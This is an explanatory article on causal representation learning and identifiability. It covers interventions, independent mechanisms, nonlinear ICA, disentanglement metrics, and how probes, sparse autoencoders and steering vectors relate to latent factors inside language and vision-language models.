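# Causal Latent Representations in Language and Vision-Language Models, and Their Use for Alignment

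## What are causal latent factors, and in what sense are they independent?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as text or images, the hidden variables that produced the data and the causal links between them. Statisticians have fitted models with hidden variables for over a century; psychologists, for instance, use factor analysis to infer a few mental traits from many test scores. Causality researchers had good methods for reasoning about causes and effects once they had a list of the relevant variables, but no such list exists for photographs or prose. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) made finding these variables a central problem for both machine learning and causality research.

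Since about 2024, researchers have applied these methods to the internal states of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and of models that take images as well as text. Part of the motive is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. If developers could express a model's internal state as a list of separate, named causes, such as the sentiment of a passage or the colour of an object, they could inspect or change one without changing the others.

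### Latent factors and the mixing function

A latent factor is a hidden variable that helped to produce the observed data. The latent factors behind a customer's review of a kettle include whether the kettle worked, how the customer felt about it and how formally the customer tends to write. Each affects many words in the review but is not itself one of them. A latent factor, or group of factors, that people can name is a concept.

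With c for the list of factors and x for the data, the basic assumption is

x = g(c)

where g is the mixing function, the unknown function that turns factors into data. The word "mixing" fits because any part of x may depend on all the factors together. In a photograph, the position of an object, the lighting and the camera angle jointly fix the value of each pixel. Shift the camera and nearly every pixel changes, though only one factor has.

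Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give a practical reason to work with factors instead of raw data, which is that changing a single pixel is rarely meaningful, while rotating the object in the picture is. "The background" also can't be defined as a fixed set of pixels, since it occupies different pixels in different images. Their version of the equation adds a noise term to g(c). In classical factor analysis, g is multiplication by a matrix. Causal representation learning allows g to be a complicated nonlinear function, which a neural network has to estimate, and allows the factors to influence one another. Because of this flexibility, many different pairs of g and c fit the same data equally well. Identifiability theory studies the conditions that narrow them down.

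### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, of the form

cᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of cᵢ, uᵢ)

The function fᵢ is the mechanism for cᵢ, the rule that determines how cᵢ depends on its direct causes (its "parents"). The noise term uᵢ represents everything else that affects cᵢ. The assignment sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse. The usual definition allows no loops in the graph formed by drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. One usually also assumes that the noise terms are statistically independent of one another, because a dependence between two of them would suggest that the model is missing a common cause.

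For the kettle reviews a toy model might have three equations:

- defect := u₁
- sentiment := f₂(defect, u₂)
- length := f₃(sentiment, u₃)

So kettles break for reasons outside the model, broken kettles annoy customers, and (let us suppose) annoyed customers write more.

An intervention replaces one of these equations from outside and leaves the others unchanged. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant and cuts it off from its causes, while a soft one only changes how the variable responds to them. If a website rewrote every review in a cheerful tone, that would be a hard intervention on sentiment. Sentiment would no longer depend on the defect, but the mechanism for length would stay the same. If a shop began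 offering instant refunds, that would be a soft intervention, because a broken kettle would still annoy people, but less.

Researchers write do(·) for an intervention, to distinguish it from observation. Customers who write angrily are more likely than average to have a broken kettle, but making a customer write angrily doesn't affect whether the kettle is broken. In symbols, p(defect | sentiment = angry) is above the ordinary defect rate, while p(defect | do(sentiment = angry)) equals it.

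There are three kinds of causal question, and a medical case from Schölkopf and colleagues illustrates them:

- **Association** concerns what goes with what: how likely is heart failure in a patient with this blood pressure?
- **Intervention** concerns the effect of acting: how would the risk change if doctors persuaded the patient to exercise regularly?
- **Counterfactual** questions concern one case that has already happened: would this patient have suffered heart failure after starting to exercise a year earlier?

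Each kind requires more than the one before it. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate fairly well, which is enough to establish an association. But storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a confounder (a common cause, such as economic development) might drive both. All three explanations can produce exactly the same data on storks and births, so collecting more of that data would not distinguish them without further assumptions. Data from an intervention, such as adding storks and measuring the birth rate, would help. A counterfactual also requires an estimate of the noise terms for the particular patient, which no one observes directly.

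### Independent mechanisms

Probability theory offers many ways to break up a joint distribution. For altitude A and temperature T, both of these are true:

p(A, T) = p(A) × p(T | A)

p(A, T) = p(T) × p(A | T)

As arithmetic, neither is better. But altitude affects temperature and temperature does not affect altitude, so only the top line follows the causes. In general the causal factorisation is a product with one term per variable:

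p(c₁, …, cₙ) = p(c₁ | direct causes of c₁) × … × p(cₙ | direct causes of cₙ)

Each term describes one mechanism. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, these terms are separate modules, so changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the form of another. Formally, the second requirement means that if each mechanism is written as a string of bits, compressing two strings together should save no space over compressing them separately.

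Schölkopf and colleagues discuss the altitude example for weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, and some invented numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a country has 100 stations, 50 low and 50 high, and each has either a mild or a cold yearly average. Low stations are mild with probability 0.8, high ones with probability 0.2. That gives 40 mild low stations and 10 mild high ones, so half of all stations are mild, and a mild station is a high one with probability 10/50 = 0.2.

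Now the weather service moves 30 stations uphill, leaving 20 low and 80 high. The physics of mountain air hasn't changed, so p(T | A) stays the same. The expected counts become 16 mild low stations, 16 mild high ones, 4 cold low ones and 64 cold high ones. The share of mild stations drops to 0.32, and the probability that a mild station is high is now 16/32 = 0.5. The table also shows a different change, in which the climate warms and the stations are back in their original places.

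| | At first | Stations moved uphill | Climate warms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal direction** | | | |
| p(high) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| p(mild given low) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| p(mild given high) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **Reverse direction** | | | |
| p(mild) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| p(high given mild) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| p(high given cold) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

In the causal direction, moving the stations changes only p(A), and the warming changes only p(T | A). In the reverse direction, each event changes both p(T) and p(A | T). Someone who had learned to guess altitude from temperature would have to start again after either event, whereas someone who had learned p(T | A) could reuse it, at least roughly, in another country. The separation would be less clean in real data. For example, if the new mountain stations all faced south, p(T | A) would shift too, because sun exposure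 affects temperature and the two-variable model leaves it out.

Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this pattern as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They propose that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only a few terms of the causal factorisation, but many or all terms of a non-causal one. One of their figures shows a robot-like hand beside a cube. When a finger moves and the cube falls, many pixels change, but very little changes in the causal variables.

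The hypothesis can serve as a learning signal. Given data from several environments (datasets, each collected under one fixed set of conditions), a method can look for the set of variables in which the fewest mechanisms differ between environments. The hypothesis only describes what usually happens, and exceptions are easy to think of. For example, street photographs taken in summer and winter differ in light, clothing and foliage, which counts as one change if the model has a variable for the season and three if it doesn't.

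### Correlated factors can still be separate

Independence of mechanisms is easy to confuse with statistical independence of the variables, where knowing the value of one variable does not help to predict the other. In the first column of the table, being high and being mild have a correlation of −0.6, so they are far from statistically independent. The mechanisms are still independent, because the stations' locations and the physics can each change without altering the other.

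Much early work on disentangled representations, in which each coordinate tracks one latent factor, looked for statistically independent coordinates. Statistical independence is the special case in which no factor causes another, and it is often the wrong goal. A fork in a photograph makes a knife more likely, but a good representation should still treat them as two objects, since someone could remove the knife and leave the fork.

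In the kettle reviews, defect and sentiment are correlated, so a method that requires statistically independent coordinates cannot include both. Its coordinates can instead be the two noise terms, which are whether the kettle broke and how the customer felt compared with what one would expect given the state of the kettle. The second term is not sentiment, so a developer who used it to adjust the sentiment of a text would be adjusting the wrong variable.

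Allowing factors to be correlated also creates a problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that if sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, their method will not recover them as separate factors, even if the two could in principle be changed separately.

### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for a given input. Each layer l applies a function f⁽ˡ⁾ to the previous layer's activation, so a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), starting from the input and ending in the output. Many researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in activation space.

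The simplest tool for finding such a direction is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input, such as its sentiment, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. High accuracy shows that one can decode the property from the activation. Low accuracy could mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

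A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

in which the directions dᵢ are the same for all inputs, and for any one input most of the strengths fᵢ are zero. Each direction with its strength is a "feature", and researchers name features by looking at the texts that switch them on. To remove a feature, one subtracts fᵢdᵢ from the activation and lets the rest of the computation run. For a sense of scale, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an autoencoder with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google. Its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations (1 would mean the same direction exactly), so the features captured most of the signal and lost some.

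The autoencoder learns one sparse way to represent activations, but another might have worked equally well. Its training therefore doesn't guarantee that the features it learns are the latent factors.

A steering vector is a vector v added to an activation a to change one property of the output, giving a + αv, where α sets the strength. To make replies more polite, a common method is to subtract the average activation on rude texts from the average on polite texts and add the difference. Activation patching is a related method that copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) distinguishes the two by purpose, with patching used to test whether restoring an activation at some position affects the prediction, and steering used to test whether modifying it can control the output. Both are interventions in the sense of a structural causal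 model whose variables are the network's activations.

A large vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines the common design, in which developers take a language model already trained on text and attach a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a set of vectors. A small network between the two, called a projector, translates these vectors into the space the language model uses for its tokens. The language model then processes pieces of image and text together.

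A visual factor such as the colour of a car could be represented in the encoder, after the projector, or deep inside the language model, and it need not be equally clear in all three. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) probed image tokens on segmentation tasks (marking which part of the picture belongs to which object) and found that visual information increased over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers, then fell steeply.

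### Two meanings of "causal"

People who call a language model's representation "causal" may mean that it tracks factors in the world that caused the text or image, or that it consists of variables in the model's computation that cause the model's output. Joshi and colleagues trace the two meanings to two research communities. Causal representation learning starts from the factors that generated the data. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, starts from units inside the network that an experimenter can alter, and need not assume anything about where the data came from.

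The kettle example shows how the two are related. The defect causes annoyance, which leads the reviewer to write certain words. When a language model reads the review, those words cause activations, which in turn cause the next word. An activation that tracks the defect is therefore an effect of the defect, by way of the text, but it may or may not itself affect what the model writes next. A developer who wants to steer the model needs variables that change its output, whereas someone checking whether the model represents the situation correctly needs variables that match the world.

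Earlier work on explaining simpler predictors drew a version of this distinction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) simulates a label that certain genes jointly determine, in data where many genes are correlated. A sparse linear model can predict the label from a few genes and leave out others that matter just as much biologically. An explanation faithful to that model assigns no importance to the omitted genes. An explanation that spreads importance across correlated genes finds more of the true causes, but also assigns importance to genes the model never uses.

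What counts as a cause also depends on how one describes the world, as two studies of planetary orbits illustrate. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the paths accurately, but when they trained it further to output gravitational forces, it produced a nonsensical law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of the task and varied how many past positions the network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the geometry of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

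The simulator used by Liu and colleagues first drew an eccentricity, a size and an orientation for each orbit, then used gravity to compute the planet's motion. The shape of the ellipse was a latent factor of each trajectory, and gravity was the mechanism. Both can fairly be called "what produced the data", so it is too quick to conclude that gravity caused the orbits and the long-memory network had learned something else. The evidence about the network also comes from probes, which cannot show what it actually computed with.

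A hidden Markov model separates the two meanings of "causal" more cleanly. It is a simple random process in which a hidden state changes from step to step and causes a visible symbol to be emitted each time. A good predictor of the next symbol computes a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state given the symbols so far. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a linear probe recovered the correct belief with high accuracy from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model. But intervening on the belief failed to control the output, even when the patch covered the whole activation and not just a few directions in it. The activations contained information about the hidden state that caused the symbols, but the intervention gave no evidence that this information drove the model's prediction.

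A failed patch is evidence only about the places where the experimenters patched, and the model may have used the same information somewhere else. In another of the experiments, intervening on the belief did steer the output, so the failure is not a general rule. But the gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses also appears with natural language. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the representations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property was uncorrelated with how much removing it hurt the predictions.

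## When can hidden factors be recovered from data?

A model of the form x = g(c) can fit a dataset perfectly and still contain the wrong factors. For any invertible function m,

x = g(c) = (g ∘ m⁻¹)(m(c))

so one can remix the factors with m, build the reverse of m into the mixing function, and produce exactly the same data. If c lists the sentiment and the formality of each review, m(c) could list their sum and their difference. Collecting more reviews would not settle which list is right, because the two models agree about every review.

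A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate how this can fail with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. It reports heads 84% of the time both when μ = 1 and σ = 1 and when μ = 2 and σ = 2. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no estimation method can recover μ from the tosses, however many there are.

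### Grades of identifiability

The order and units of the factors are a matter of convention, so theorists usually prove only that all perfectly fitting models give the same factors up to some class of differences. A larger class means a weaker guarantee. We write c for the true factors and ĉ for the learned ones.

Under identifiability up to an invertible linear map, ĉ = Ac + b for some invertible matrix A, so each learned coordinate may be a weighted sum of all the true factors. This is enough for classification with a linear probe, because the probe's weights can compensate for A. Raising sentiment by one unit always moves ĉ by the same vector (a column of A), so a fixed steering vector for sentiment also exists. But the developer needs labels or contrasting examples to find it, and changing a single coordinate of ĉ will usually change several factors.

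Identifiability up to blocks means that the factors fall into groups, called blocks, and each learned block contains all the information about one true block and none about the others. If one block holds the content of a passage and another holds its style, a developer can change the style without changing the content. The developer still cannot edit a single fact separately, because the facts may be mixed together within the content block.

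If factors are identifiable up to permutation and scaling, each learned coordinate is a single true factor multiplied by a constant. A developer who worked out which coordinate is the colour of a car could then change the colour and nothing else. Many theorems for the nonlinear case give a slightly weaker guarantee, that each factor can be recovered up to an invertible function of its own. The factors are still separate, but equal steps along a coordinate need not be equal steps in the factor.

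Papers sometimes use the same name for different grades. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues use "affine identifiability" for recovery up to permutation, scaling and a shift, while other researchers use "affine" for recovery up to any invertible linear map, a much weaker guarantee. Even the strongest grade doesn't ensure that a factor is meaningful. Moran and Aragam give the example of principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising data, whose components are well defined but often have no clear interpretation.

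### Why the data alone are not enough

Let sentiment c₁ and formality c₂ be independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

r₁ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

r₂ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

The factors c₁ and c₂ are also independent standard Gaussians, so their scatter plot is a round cloud that looks the same however it is rotated. A model whose factors are "warm but informal" and "warm and formal" therefore fits the data as well as one whose factors are sentiment and formality.

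If the mixing is linear, this problem disappears when the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. For example, two independent factors distributed uniformly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one coordinate forces the other towards zero, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the factors, up to permutation and scaling, by searching for coordinates that are independent.

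When the mixing is nonlinear, requiring the factors to be independent rules out very little. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction that Darmois published in 1952. It works for any two variables, such as height and weight, and replaces each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of height. Height and this percentile could therefore be the two independent factors behind the data. But starting with any smooth blend of height and weight, instead of height, gives another valid pair. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; full version 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions unless one restricts the mixing function.

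Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved an impossibility result aimed at the neural networks of the time. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. Suppose a method finds a representation that perfectly disentangles the original factors. A second generative model, built on the remixed factors, produces the same data, and the representation is completely entangled with respect to those factors. Since the method's only input is the data, it can't succeed for both models.

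They also trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the method, and there was no apparent way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

The theorem is about arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution anyway. This could well happen, though a developer would have no guarantee that it had happened.

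### How an intervention breaks the tie

Suppose the kettle factory starts shipping some excellent kettles and some dreadful ones. The variance of customers' sentiment then rises from 1 to 4, while the distribution of formality stays the same.

| | Variance of first coordinate | Variance of second coordinate | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True axes, before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True axes, after | 4 | 1 | 0 |
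| Rotated axes, before | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated axes, after | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Only one of the three numbers has changed in the true axes, whereas all three have changed in the rotated axes and the coordinates have become correlated. For a rotation by any angle θ, the new covariance is 1.5 × sin 2θ. This is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and those rotations just swap the axes or flip their signs. So someone who prefers the explanation with the fewest changes will choose sentiment and formality, up to order and sign.

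This preference applies the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, and it can mislead. If some event had stretched the cloud along r₁ instead, the same rule would have picked the rotated axes. If the event had raised both variances to 4, the cloud would still be round and every rotation would still fit.

With more factors, it helps to look at the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the rotated axes, the factory's change lowers each of the four entries of this inverse by 0.375. Because the four decreases are equal, they form a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here (1, 1). That vector is the direction of the sentiment axis in the rotated coordinates, so the change in the data identifies the factor that changed.

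As Moran and Aragam explain, Squires and colleagues (2023) turned this into a theorem. They assume linear mixing, linear causal links between the factors, and one "perfect" intervention per factor, which cuts that factor off from its causes. Intervening on a factor that has no causes among the others leaves a rank-one change, and repeating the step reveals the rest in causal order. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) extended the result to nonlinear mixing, for Gaussian factors with linear links. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) also drop the restrictions on the links, but they need two perfect interventions per factor, with clearly different effects, and must know which two datasets belong to the same factor.

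However, the interventions may not need to be causal. Yao and colleagues simulated three variables in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, then replaced z₂ with fresh noise while z₃ still depended on the old z₂. No real intervention could do this, because it removes the effect of z₂ on z₃ without changing z₃. They trained a network to keep the information in the data and to find two coordinates whose distribution stayed the same. Those coordinates predicted z₁ and z₃ with an R² of about 0.86 and 0.87, but z₂ with an R² of only 0.07. The method needed a known pattern of what changes and what stays the same. Causal assumptions matter more for the next step, working out which factor affects which.

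### Several environments, and how many

An environment may change many factors at once, and developers often know only that two datasets differ, such as reviews from two countries. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) proves that such environments can identify independent factors even under general nonlinear mixing, if the environment's effect on the factors' distributions is strong and varied enough.

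A simpler proof, which Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch, shows where the number of environments comes from. Suppose the n factors are independent within each environment e, and that changing the environment only changes the weight λ on some function q of each factor. (For a Gaussian whose variance changes, q is the square.) Leaving out constants, the log density of a data point is

log pₑ(x) = Σᵢ [bᵢ(cᵢ) + λₑᵢ qᵢ(cᵢ)] + J(x)

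where bᵢ is the part of factor i's log density that never changes, and J(x) accounts for how the mixing function stretches and squeezes space. J(x) is the awkward term, since it depends on the whole unknown function g, but it is the same in all environments. Subtracting a baseline environment removes it:

log pₑ(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ (λₑᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(cᵢ)

The left side depends only on the data, so a rival model with factors ĉ must give the same value. Each environment beyond the baseline therefore gives one linear equation relating the n true quantities qᵢ(cᵢ) to the n rival ones. Solving for n unknowns takes n independent equations, so the method needs n environments plus the baseline. The rival quantities are then a linear mix of the true ones, which linear ICA can undo if the factors are also independent in the pooled data. The method recovers q(c) rather than c, so it loses the sign of each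 factor when q is the square.

Two environments that differ from the baseline in the same proportions together supply only one equation, so only distinct kinds of change count. The theorems about interventions give similar numbers for a simpler reason, which is that an experiment on one factor provides little information about how to separate the others. The kettle example needed only one extra environment because it was limited to rotations.

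This requirement is hard to meet for language models. One layer often computes a few thousand numbers, and if they encoded that many factors, these theorems would require thousands of suitably different datasets. A developer who cares about only a few concepts may do better to try to recover a block of factors.

*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu et al., 2026) shows that the same subtraction underlies many separate theorems, including several about interventions. It also uses the subtraction to study when a model that is right about the observed environments must be right about a new one. For example, if the assumptions imply that the effects of two changes add up on the log scale, then data from the baseline and from each change alone determine the distribution under both changes together. Without an assumption that connects the new environment to the old ones, two models can agree on all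 the training data but disagree about the new environment.

### Pairs, sequences and sparsity

Sometimes the data come in pairs that share some factors, such as an image and its caption, or a review and a more formal rewrite of it. An encoder can be trained to give both members of a pair the same output. An encoder that always returned zero would meet this condition, so the output must also retain all the information about the shared factors. Yao and colleagues prove that, under these two conditions, the encoder recovers the shared factors as a block. The factors that differ within a pair generally remain unidentified. If there are enough kinds of pair to isolate each factor, the blocks shrink to single factors. Sparse shift autoencoders use pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts.

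Sequences such as video add another kind of constraint. If the factors evolve independently, each factor's present value is independent of the others' past values at every lag. Most remixed factors violate this at some lag. Hyvärinen and colleagues report a 2017 theorem by Hyvärinen and Morioka that recovers each factor up to a monotonic function if the factors depend strongly enough on their own past and are sufficiently non-Gaussian. The second condition matters because two Gaussian series with the same autocorrelation can be rotated without a detectable change, like the round cloud.

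Sparsity assumptions restrict the mixing function instead. If sentiment affects some words and formality affects others, a rotated factor would affect both sets, so the true axes are the ones with the fewest links to the data. One version requires "anchor features", observed variables that each depend on only one factor. In the kettle reviews, the word "leaked" might nearly qualify. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves that a related condition identifies independent factors without environment labels. This result is attractive for anyone with a single large dataset, but the sparsity assumption fits raw images poorly because the links between factors and pixels are dense.

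Discrete factors are easier to recover than continuous ones. A continuous scale can be stretched or rotated, but the two values of a yes-or-no variable can only be swapped. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) show that a single dataset, with no interventions, can be enough to recover binary factors up to relabelling. Their applications include educational tests, where the hidden factors are the skills a student has or hasn't mastered and the data are the student's answers. The theorem holds for almost all parameter values, provided that the links between factors and observations are sparse and the observations are independent of one another given the factors.

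### When an assumption is wrong

That last condition often fails. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray. The factor of interest is the state of a patient's lung cancer, but the image also depends on how deeply the patient breathed in, which the disease can affect. Breathing changes many regions of the image together, so two regions remain correlated even among patients with the same disease state. Earlier proofs that assume the regions are independent given the disease state no longer apply.

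Li and colleagues split the observations into three parts and treat the leftover dependence between them as a disturbance to the equations that would hold without it. In those equations, each state of the hidden factors corresponds to a number, called a spectral value, which the disturbance can shift by a limited amount. If the gaps between the spectral values are large compared with the shifts, one can still tell the states apart and recover the factors as a single block, free of the noise. Separating the factors from one another requires further assumptions, including independence and sparsity. When the gaps are too small, the theorem instead gives an error bound proportional to the disturbance.

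The bound is probably the more useful of the two results. If a hidden factor varies continuously, neighbouring states produce almost identical data, so clear gaps between their spectral values seem unlikely. No one expects the assumptions to hold exactly for language models, so a guarantee that weakens gradually is more useful there than one that holds perfectly or not at all.

### Scoring the recovered factors

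Researchers usually test a method by generating data from known factors and comparing those factors with the learned ones. The most common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To calculate it, they take the absolute correlation between every learned coordinate and every true factor, match coordinates to factors one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible, and average over the matched pairs. Recovery up to permutation and scaling gives an MCC of 1. For recovery up to a linear map, the usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true factors that a linear regression on the learned coordinates explains.

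Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed three scores that are often used together. Computing them involves training a predictor for each true factor and recording how important each learned coordinate is to that predictor.

- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate is important for only one factor. For each coordinate, one turns its importances into shares that sum to 1, and subtracts their entropy from 1, on a scale where equal shares have an entropy of 1.
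- Completeness applies the same formula to each factor, and is high if a single coordinate captures it.
- Informativeness measures how accurately the predictors recover the factors.

The rotated kettle factors show how much these scores can differ. Each rotated coordinate is equally important for sentiment and formality, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0. Informativeness and R² are perfect because the rotation loses no information. The MCC is 0.71, which looks respectable even though the two factors are mixed as much as a rotation allows.

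Joshi, Saulus and colleagues tested such scores systematically in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026). They generated the "learned" factors by formula instead of training a network, so they knew the correct result in every case and could attribute any error to the metric. Every metric they examined in detail failed in at least one common setting.

Correlated factors inflate the MCC. Suppose one learned coordinate is sentiment plus half of formality, and the other is formality plus half of sentiment. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, though the learned coordinates are as mixed as before. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of an entangled representation approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1, and they observed falsely high scores of up to 0.97. The disentanglement score can instead be too low, falling close to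 zero after modest linear mixing even though all the information is still there.

The MCC also ignores missing factors. It scores only matched pairs, so a representation that captures one factor perfectly and omits the rest gets a 1. R² drops when factors are missing, but it doesn't always show whether the omission loses information. For example, in an electrical circuit, temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so a representation of temperature and current contains all the information about all four quantities. None of the metrics reliably accounted for this kind of redundancy when a missing factor depended on two others jointly.

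Evaluation scores can also be misleading when a representation has many more coordinates than factors, as is usual with sparse autoencoders. When several coordinates jointly encoded each factor, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of coordinates per factor grew from two to ten, even though each factor remained fully recoverable. For a linearly entangled representation, the disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per factor grew from 1.5 to 10.

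The most worrying result for work on language models is that random numbers unrelated to the true factors got an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. The matching step searches through many coordinates for the best correlation, and in a small sample some will correlate with a true factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable once there is more than about one coordinate for every ten samples. A layer with 4,096 coordinates would need some 41,000 labelled examples to stay below that limit, and with 400 examples it would exceed the limit about a hundredfold. They recommend reporting a random representation's score alongside the learned one's, which would at least expose this error. R² stayed near zero for noise, but it can't distinguish separate factors from a linear mixture of them.

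## Does predicting the next token lead a model to encode the factors behind the text?

Training adjusts a language model to give more probability to the token that actually comes next, not to recover latent factors. But knowing that a review is angry, or that it is in French, makes the next word easier to predict, so a good predictor is unlikely to ignore such factors. It is less obvious that it must represent them in a form a developer could read or edit.

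### The linear representation hypothesis

The hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". Researchers have since found similar patterns inside language models for sentiment, truthfulness and many other properties. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes linear probes that separated concepts related to trustworthiness early in training.

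People use the name for several different claims. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three:

- **Separability**: a linear probe can tell apart inputs that differ in the concept.
- **Directions**: each concept has its own direction in activation space.
- **Additivity**: the vector for a combination of concepts is the sum of the vectors for its parts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as h = emb(C₁) + … + emb(Cₙ), where h is the activation.

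Separability is the weakest of these properties. Suppose informal texts have the activation (0, 0) when negative and (1, 0) when positive, while formal texts have (0, 2) when negative and (1, 5) when positive. The first coordinate separates positive from negative texts perfectly. But making an informal text positive requires adding (1, 0), while making a formal text positive requires adding (1, 3), so no single steering vector is right for both.

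Precise versions usually start from the last step of a language model, which computes

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, f(x) is the activation at the final layer, g(y) is the token's weight vector, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) uses this formula to define what it means for a vector to represent a binary concept. The definition relies on counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Adding the gender vector to f(x) must make the model favour the female word in such pairs, without affecting any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French.

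*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for any invertible matrix A, one can replace g(y) with A g(y) and f(x) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹ f(x) without changing any prediction. This replacement can change angles. If A doubles the first coordinate, the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. So the ordinary angle between two concept directions depends partly on how the model happens to store its vectors.

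Park and colleagues replace the ordinary dot product with a "causal inner product", chosen so that concepts that can vary independently of each other are perpendicular. They estimate the inner product of u and v as uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors g(y). This inner product also converts the direction that a probe uses to measure a concept into the direction that steers it. "Causal" here refers to changing one property of the output while leaving others alone, not to what caused the text.

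*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in "which representations they treat as the same". Stretching the space with A preserves separability and additivity but generally not right angles, so a claim about right angles must specify the inner product.

### What two equally good predictors share

Roeder and colleagues (2021) asked how different two models can be inside if they make identical predictions. Taking logarithms of the formula for p(y | x), and subtracting the same expression for a reference token y₀, removes Z(x):

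(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x)

The right side is the same for both models. If f(x) has d coordinates, then d tokens with linearly independent difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) give enough equations to solve for f(x). The two models' activations are therefore equal up to an invertible linear map.

This is the same subtraction used earlier to identify factors from several environments. Here, the texts that precede each token serve as one environment, so a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens supplies far more environments than any developer could collect on purpose. The diversity condition requires enough of the difference vectors to be independent, and real models seem to come close to meeting it.

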